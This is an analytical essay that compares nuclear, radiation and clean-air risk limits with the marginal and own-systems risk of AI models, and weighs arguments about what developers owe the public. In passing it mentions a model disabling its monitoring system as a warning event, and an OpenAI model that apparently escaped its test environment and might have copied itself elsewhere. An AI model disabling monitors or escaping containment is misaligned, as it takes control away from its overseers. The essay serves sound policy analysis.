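In an invented example, people in a town receive radiation from a power plant, a hospital's waste and a research laboratory. If each source has a constraint of 0.3 millisieverts, nobody can receive more than 0.9 in total. A fourth source with the same constraint could raise the total to 1.2, so to keep it within a limit of 1, the authority would have to give the new source a constraint of 0.1 or tighten the others.

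Workers have a higher limit, ordinarily 20 millisieverts a year, which also applies to their total dose from all authorised practices. A contractor who receives 12 millisieverts at one plant can ordinarily receive only 8 more at other plants that year. Someone therefore has to keep a record of each worker's total dose, because the second plant's measurements would not include the first 12.

Even when a source stays within its constraint, its benefits must outweigh the harm it may do, and its operator must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). In the United States, a proposal published in July would replace the ALARA principle but keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public (NRC, 2026). ANS's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the proposal would also raise the limit on effluent releases. Operators could then have less reason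 to keep doses far below the dose limits.

Regulators can divide the limit among sources because the ICRP assumes that cancer risk increases in proportion to radiation dose. An extra 0.1 millisieverts therefore adds the same risk whatever dose the person has already received, so regulators can examine each source separately and add up the results.

The marginal risks of AI models don't work this way. In the earlier example, the developers of all five equivalent models would have met even the strictest limit on marginal risk.

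Limits on own-systems risk would work better, because the total risk from the developers' systems can't exceed the sum of those risks. Such limits are the closest AI equivalent of dose constraints. The regulator would still need to reassess every developer when a new model appeared, since attackers might combine it with existing models, which would raise other developers' own-systems risk.

The 1 millisievert limit excludes natural radiation and medical treatment. Natural sources account for by far the largest part of the public's exposure, but the ICRP does not accept this as a reason to pay less attention to smaller man-made sources that are easier to control. An AI developer would be making the argument the ICRP rejects if it dismissed its own contribution because the existing risk was already large.

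The ICRP also warns against artificially dividing a source to avoid protective action, or combining sources to exaggerate the need for it. An AI regulator would likewise have to decide whether a limit applied to a model, to all versions of that model or to the whole company. A limit for each model would be the easiest to evade, because a developer could spread the same work over more models.

### Using up clean air

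Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national ceilings on the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air. Where the air is much cleaner than the ceiling requires, a ceiling alone would let industry pollute until the air only just met it. The Act therefore also limits deterioration in clean areas. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration New Source Review* (2007) explains that, for some pollutants, this limit is an "increment", the most that the concentration may rise above a baseline.

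Increments are smaller in places that need more protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Ambient Air Increments* allows the yearly average of nitrogen dioxide to rise by 2.5 micrograms per cubic metre in Class I areas, which include large national parks, and by 25 in Class II areas, which cover most of the country. For the finest particles, the increments are 1 microgram per cubic metre in Class I areas and 4 in Class II areas.

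The highest concentration a clean area may reach is the lower of two figures:

the national ceiling, or the baseline concentration + the increment

Suppose the ceiling for nitrogen dioxide is 100 micrograms per cubic meter and a Class II area has a baseline of 30. The allowed increment is 25, so the concentration may rise to 55. One factory adds 10 and a second adds 9, which brings the concentration to 49. A third factory that planned to add 8 would have to cut its contribution to 6, because 8 would bring the concentration to 57. In an area with a baseline of 90, the increment would allow 115, so the ceiling of 100 would apply instead.

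Each of the three factories adds far less than 25 micrograms. If the baseline moved up after each permit, the regulator could approve all three and many more. With a fixed baseline, each factory uses up part of a shared allowance. If the developers in the six-release example had shared an allowance of 0.6 percentage points above the original 1.0%, the fourth release would have exceeded it, even though total risk would still have been below a ceiling of 2.0%.

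The drawback is that early applicants get most of the allowance. The third factory has to change its plans even though it is cleaner than either of the first two. A similar rule for AI would favour the companies that released dangerous models first, unless the regulator reserved part of the allowance or made existing developers give some back.

The baseline date also affects which emissions count as additions. For smaller sources of pollution, the date generally depends on when the first large new source in the area applies for a permit, and anything the smaller sources emitted before then is part of the baseline. If an AI regulator started counting in 2027, the risk from every earlier model would likewise be part of the baseline.

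Regulators mostly calculate how much of an increment new sources have used by modelling how their emissions spread. The EPA's 2007 notice proposed refinements to those methods. Because the calculation covers only changes since the baseline date, regulators can keep a running total without knowing exactly how polluted the air was initially. They still need the actual concentration to check compliance with the ceiling. Even before it had a credible estimate of total risk, an AI regulator could similarly add up estimated increases since a fixed date, provided each increase was measured from the level of risk after the previous release.

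States have much of the responsibility for keeping these sums. The eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* requires every state to have a plan with emission limits that prevent significant deterioration. A state must justify any revision to its plan that would make the air worse than the baseline. Another federal rule in the eCFR applies to clean areas where the federal government has rejected a state's plan, so a state can't avoid these requirements by submitting a poor one.

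### A transport rule with no ceiling

French transport engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The rule sets no maximum risk and doesn't require anyone to add up risks.

Suppose a city's metro lines have 2 deaths per billion journeys. A new driverless line passes if it is expected to have 2 or fewer. "Globally" means that engineers compare the total risk of each system, so they could accept slightly more risk from the doors if the risk of collisions fell by at least as much.

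Under GAMAB, the regulator doesn't have to decide how many deaths are acceptable. This is reasonable when the existing metro has a long safety record that passengers and the government already accept. But if the existing lines had 200 deaths per billion journeys, a new line with 199 would also pass, even though being slightly safer than the old lines doesn't mean it should be built.

The rule also limits a rate rather than a total. If the new line doubled the number of journeys at the same risk per journey, expected deaths would double too. They would not double if the new line simply replaced an old one. An AI model that is as safe as its rivals can also add to total risk if people use it in addition to the rivals' models.

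OpenAI's competitor clause partly resembles GAMAB, because the company may relax its safeguards only if they remain more protective than the rival's. But GAMAB compares a new system with the state of the art, which tends to improve over time, whereas OpenAI's clause uses a rival that may be the most careless company in the industry. A true AI version of GAMAB would require each developer to be at least as safe as the best-protected model of similar capability. That would stop safeguards from eroding, but it could still permit too much risk if even the best-protected model were unsafe.

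### What an AI regulator would need

The rules differ in what their ceilings cover and in who has to keep the running sum.

| Rule | What the ceiling covers | Closest AI quantity | Who keeps the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Accidents at one reactor | Own-systems risk | The operator, with NRC review |
| EU radiation directive | One person's dose from all authorised practices | Total risk from all regulated developers | National authorities, with records from operators |
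| Clean Air Act | Pollution in one area from all sources | Total risk | States and the EPA |
| GAMAB | No ceiling | Comparison with existing models | Nobody |

AI has no agreed risk ceiling. The NRC derives its guidelines from a policy that nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks people face. To apply the same standard to AI, suppose an ordinary person has a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. A tenth of a percent of that is 1 in 2 million. The yearly probability of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would therefore have to be below 1 in 2 million, while one that killed 1% of people could be a hundred times as likely. Better measurement would not settle which standard to use. Governments might choose a looser one for a technology with large benefits, or a stricter one for extinction, since it would also prevent future generations from existing.

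To apply its safety goal, the NRC uses core damage as a stand-in for the risk of fatal cancer and large early releases as a stand-in for the risk of early death, because operators can estimate both without modelling everything that would happen afterwards. An AI regulator could set similar limits on warning events, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights or a model disabling its monitoring system. It would then need evidence of how often such events would lead to a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can study how a damaged core behaves, but nobody has a comparable model of what a thief would do with stolen weights.

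Total risk can be estimated with a model even when there have been no past catastrophes. Most reactors have never had a core damage accident, so their core damage frequencies also come from models. But each model describes a particular plant as built and operated, and many of the plant's parts have known failure rates. For radiation, the ICRP publishes standard values for converting exposure into dose, so different operators can calculate doses in the same way, whereas AI developers have no comparable shared method.

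Even nuclear risk models leave out important causes of accidents. The NRC acknowledges that these models can't explicitly include the effects of how well an organisation performs. This gap could be at least as serious for AI developers. For example, tests of Anthropic's models would not have revealed that its contractors were using them without biology filters.

Keeping a running total of risk across the industry would require something like the public body described earlier. As a smaller first step, a regulator could require each developer to publish its own-systems risk on a fixed date and then report every later change from that level, including changes caused by wider use or weaker safeguards. Nuclear operators do something similar for each plant without needing their competitors' confidential information.

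Developers might ask such a regulator to approve very small increases without an estimate of the total, as the NRC does in Region III. But the NRC makes an exception when there are signs that the total is far too high. Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is roughly 1% a year, or 20,000 times the limit of 1 in 2 million. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 20 times the limit. A regulator using the NRC's approach would have to decide whether such warnings count as signs that the total is far too high. If they do, a small marginal risk would not be enough to justify a release.

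## Arguments over which quantity developers owe the public

US nuclear regulators can ask an operator for both the added risk and the total risk. AI developers still largely choose which to report, and people disagree about which one developers owe the public. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the quantity that should guide a developer's decision to build or release a model with the quantity it should publish. A company could base that decision on marginal risk and still publish the risk from its own systems.

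### Deciding by the difference a model makes

If a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not a developer releases its model, withholding the model does not reduce the risk of it. *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), argues for judging acts by the difference they make. Parfit rejected the view that each participant is responsible for a fixed share of what a group brings about. On his view, a developer's Shapley share would be a poor guide to whether it should stop.

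Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) describes wounded men lying thirsty in a desert, and many helpers who can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to them. Each pint gives every man a little more to drink until the cart is full, after which there is no reason to add another because it would only overflow. There may likewise be no reason to add a costly safeguard if a rival's model already gives attackers the help that the safeguard would block.

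In the same example, each pint gives each man only a drop, which he might not notice, but Parfit thinks it is a mistake to ignore tiny effects on very many people. A tiny marginal risk of a catastrophe can likewise mean many expected deaths, so someone who decides by marginal risk still has to ask whether that risk is acceptable.

Anthropic applies marginal reasoning to the decision whether to pause. Its July 2026 policy says that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that one developer pausing alone could increase that risk by leaving careless developers to set the pace. When Anthropic announced the new approach in February, it also said that its tests often left a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could show neither that a model's risks were low nor that they were high. That gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

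Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defended it in a personal essay the same month. He expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also argued that a company is more credible proposing a slowdown while it is winning. He could imagine circumstances that would justify a lone pause, but he doubted that he could define them well enough for Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

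One reader of Karnofsky's essay questioned the division of developers into careful and careless ones, arguing that a company that speeds up to match a careless rival is no longer being careful. Another objected that political support for a slowdown depends partly on the companies, since Anthropic could tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the collective action problem is real but argue that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should push for it harder than it has. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic's recommendations to the industry describe what it would take to keep everyone safe. If Anthropic does less than it recommends, its safeguards are insufficient by its own standard.

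These replies show how much the argument relies on a forecast of how others would react, though none shows that a lone pause would reduce risk. Anthropic makes that forecast itself, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that it should continue.

### "Everyone else is doing it"

In an online essay opposing marginal risk, published in April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger compares AI developers to careless biology laboratories. In his example, a laboratory's poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and its managers learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously doesn't make their conduct acceptable. He grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone endangering everybody's lives.

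The laboratory example is a weaker objection to marginal risk than it seems. Each of the two laboratories has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is 21.4%. The second laboratory's marginal risk is therefore about 10 percentage points, nearly as high as its own-systems risk. Its managers could not use a correct calculation of marginal risk to excuse themselves.

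The excuse is more effective when many laboratories are careless. With ten such laboratories, the yearly chance of a pandemic is about 70%, but each one's marginal risk is only 3.8 percentage points. Each laboratory is as dangerous as before, but it can report a third of the marginal risk it would have had alone. Krueger's objection is much stronger in this case, because each laboratory looks better when the others behave worse.

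Krueger adds that reducing the probability of human extinction to a third or a tenth would not make an unacceptable risk acceptable. The three-developer race showed that one developer's marginal risk can be much less than a tenth of the total. But a comparison with rivals cannot establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on its size.

One reader objected that Krueger was attacking an argument nobody makes. The reader wrote that people who work on advanced AI believe they improve the odds of a good future, and don't defend themselves by saying they add only a little harm. Krueger replied that he was criticizing how institutions had adopted marginal risk as a concept, whatever individuals believed about their own work.

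Developers have used both justifications. Amodei justifies Anthropic's existence by claiming that it improves the odds. Anthropic's former competitor clause, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, relied on the other argument, that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". A company can support this second claim by comparing its model and safeguards with a rival's. But a low marginal risk for one model is not evidence for the first claim, which requires the company to show that its research, example and political influence prevent more harm than its models and the competition they create will cause.

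### When rivals might change course

Krueger's other main objection is that marginal reasoning discourages cooperation. He argues that developers should be agreeing not to build AI that poses unacceptable risks, and that a company that subtracts its rivals' risk assumes they will build it.

Parfit explains how this can happen even if everyone reasons correctly. A person deciding what to do counts other people's choices as part of the circumstances, but when a group decides what to do together, its members' choices are no longer fixed. Each member may therefore do the best they can, given what the others do, while the group does much worse than it could have.

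He pictures the possible outcomes as a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground. In a "flat valley", nobody can climb by acting alone, but a group that moves together can. On a "lower peak", a case Parfit takes from the philosopher Donald Regan, anyone who moves alone goes downhill, although the group could reach a higher peak together. In an invented example with two AI developers, the total risk over a decade might be as follows:

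| What the developers do | Flat valley | Lower peak |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | 10% |
| One races and the other holds back | 10% | 12% |
| Both hold back | 2% | 2% |

If two developers are racing, neither can reduce the risk by holding back alone, but together they could cut it from 10% to 2%.

When a developer isn't sure what its rival will do, the better choice differs between the two cases. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that the rival will hold back. In the flat valley, holding back gives an expected risk of 9.6%, compared with 10% for racing. Holding back can't increase the risk there, so it is the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will do the same. On the lower peak, holding back gives an expected risk of 11.5%, compared with 10.1% for racing. There, holding back reduces the risk only if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in six.

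Anthropic's warning about a lone pause describes a lower peak, where one developer pausing alone makes things worse even though a joint pause would make them better. Its critics could answer that developers are really in a flat valley, where pausing alone makes no difference, or that others are more likely to join than Anthropic thinks. Parfit observes that any small loss from acting alone turns a flat valley into a lower peak. For this argument, however, the loss has to be an increase in danger to the public. Losing revenue by pausing does not itself make a catastrophe more likely, but losing influence over how others build AI may.

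A developer may also be able to change its rival's mind. If a public offer to hold back together raised the chance of the rival doing so from 5% to 50%, the expected risk on the lower peak would be 7% for holding back and 11% for racing. An analyst who treated the 5% as fixed would miss this, but could include the offer's effect on the rival and still reason entirely in terms of marginal risk. The possibility of cooperation is therefore an objection to the narrow version of marginal risk that developers use for individual models, which compares the world with a release to the same world without it.

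Parfit was fairly optimistic about such problems. If people know that they all want the best outcome, each can usually predict that the others will aim for it. AI developers have less reason to be confident, since they may not share aims and cannot easily check whether a rival has held back.

### Two gunmen

Marginal reasoning gives strange results when several people's acts are each enough to cause the same harm. In one of Parfit's examples, two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal, so neither man's shot made a difference on its own. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, describes the general puzzle, in which a group appears to harm somebody although no individual act appears to.

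In 1984, Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, defines the error Parfit was attacking as judging an act by its consequences but counting only what that one act brings about. This part of Parfit's work seems most useful to critics of marginal risk.

Parfit later withdrew this view, writing in the 1988 draft that "the mistake was mine" and that single acts were enough to explain what the gunmen did wrong. If neither man knew about the other, each had every reason to believe that he was killing someone, and each deserves as much blame as a successful murderer. If they had agreed to shoot, each man's promise made the other's shot more likely, so the promises made a difference even though the shots did not. For the difficult case, in which each was certain without any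 agreement that the other would fire, Parfit looked at why they fired. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects his earlier view and bases the wrong on the intentions of the people who act.

This revised account still does little to justify AI developers' releases. Suppose five companies have released equivalent models, and each calculates a marginal risk of zero. The first company's release did make a difference, because attackers had no equivalent model to use before it. The other companies may have gone ahead because they expected everyone else to, and their own plans may have encouraged that expectation. A marginal risk of zero, calculated after all five releases, doesn't show whether those earlier decisions were justified.

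### The asbestos cases

English courts have had to decide similar questions in cases about mesothelioma, a fatal cancer almost always caused by inhaling asbestos fibres. Many victims had worked for several employers who negligently exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had started the disease, so claimants could not meet the usual test of showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act.

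In the leading case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), the House of Lords held the employers liable. According to Law Gazette's *Personal injury law*, the decision was unanimous, and Lord Bingham said that a ruling for the employers would "reflect no credit on the law". Under the new rule, claimants only had to show that an employer's breach of duty had materially increased their risk of getting the disease.

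In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma the same year, so a victim can now claim full compensation from any responsible employer, even one that contributed only a tenth of the risk. That employer can seek contributions from the others.

In the later case of *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld a company's liability even though it had increased a worker's exposure to dust by only 18% above what she would have inhaled from the general atmosphere. If the risk is proportional to exposure, there was about a 15% chance that the company's dust caused her illness. The company argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her background exposure, but the court rejected this argument.

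The cases give some support to the view that a small marginal risk is a poor excuse. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer that raised an existing risk by 18% could not defend itself by saying the increase was small. But the rule requires an increase in risk, so it is much less clear that it would cover one of five equivalent models, which adds no risk as long as the other four are available. That situation is closer to Williams and colleagues' hypothetical worker, for whom exposure at any two of five mines was enough, than to the real cases.

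The rule is also an exception, and the House of Lords narrowly refused to extend a similar principle to medical negligence in general. The asbestos employers had breached an established duty, and the workers they owed it to were already ill or dead when the courts ruled. The duties of AI developers are much less settled. The judges were also deciding who should pay for a harm after it happened, and their reasons for making negligent employers pay don't determine what a company should tell the public beforehand.

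### What the public can do with each figure

Even if a developer should decide by marginal risk, it doesn't follow that it should publish only marginal risk, because its readers have different choices to make. Parfit's distinction applies here too. A single company has to take its rivals' conduct as given, but a government that can regulate every company doesn't.

In the example of five equivalent models, a government that saw only the companies' marginal risks would see five zeros. It could not tell from them that a rule covering all five companies could remove the entire risk of 5% a year. So if decisions should depend on the difference they make, the government has a reason to ask for the absolute risk. To decide about one company, it would also need that company's marginal risk.

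Anthropic's collective action argument supports the same conclusion, because if the risk to the ecosystem as a whole is what matters, the public needs to know how high that risk is. Anthropic seems to accept much of this, since its Risk Report rules require it to analyse own-systems risk. It has also said it hopes that publicising the gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations will contribute to better policy. Williams and Freund point out that the reports let the company say that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

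The combination predates the current policy. In 2023, when Karnofsky was working with METR on the first policies of this kind, METR suggested that a developer could keep going if less careful rivals were racing ahead, as long as it told its employees, its board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe. The developer could thus base its decision on marginal risk but would have to disclose the absolute level. Karnofsky now thinks this wording relied on a clearer line between safe and unsafe than the tests can provide. More than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer in that position would also have to publish its uncertainty about the level.

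Publishing a report also has a marginal effect. Suppose a candid report raised by one percentage point the chance of rules that would halve a 5% yearly risk. The expected risk would fall by 0.025 percentage points, which is more than any of the five companies could achieve by withdrawing its model. Nobody knows how much influence a report would have, but a company that takes marginal reasoning seriously should count that effect.

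Developers can fairly object that they should not be blamed for risks that exist anyway. This is a good reason not to present total risk as if one model caused it all. It is a weaker objection to publishing own-systems risk, which leaves out catastrophes that involve only other companies' models. In the first invented example, attackers used the developer's model in 50 catastrophes, 30 of which would have happened without it. The developer could publish both numbers and let readers decide how much the 30 should count.

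Developers that disclose their risk estimates may also look worse than those that don't. If one company reports a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and its rival reports nothing, customers may choose the rival even if it is more dangerous. Voluntary disclosure could therefore put the most honest companies at a disadvantage, which is a strong argument for requiring the same figures from everyone.

Whether a company reports honestly may depend on what happens when it finds a high risk. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a pause, so the company had a reason to avoid that finding. Karnofsky expects the Risk Reports to be more honest because a bad result has no automatic consequence. Williams and Freund see a similar problem with competitor clauses, which would tempt a company to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. If marginal risk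 decides whether a company may proceed, the company will be under more pressure to understate it than any other figure.

Removing the consequences makes it easier to be candid, but it also makes the report less effective as a warning. Williams and Freund think a report that admits unacceptable risk while defending a release would provoke much less reaction than a pause. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic presumably decides for itself whether it has met its standard of a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the arguments of all relevant developers.

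Such a judge would have to know who bears the burden of proof. When Bommasani and colleagues first applied marginal risk to AI policy, they expected people who wanted restrictions to show that open models added danger. Krueger puts the burden on developers. Discussing an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, he argued that the company had to demonstrate with very high confidence that the model had not copied itself elsewhere, and that outsiders did not have to show that it probably had. A developer that has to prove its models are safe cannot do so with marginal risk alone, because the total risk can be high even when a model adds little to it.
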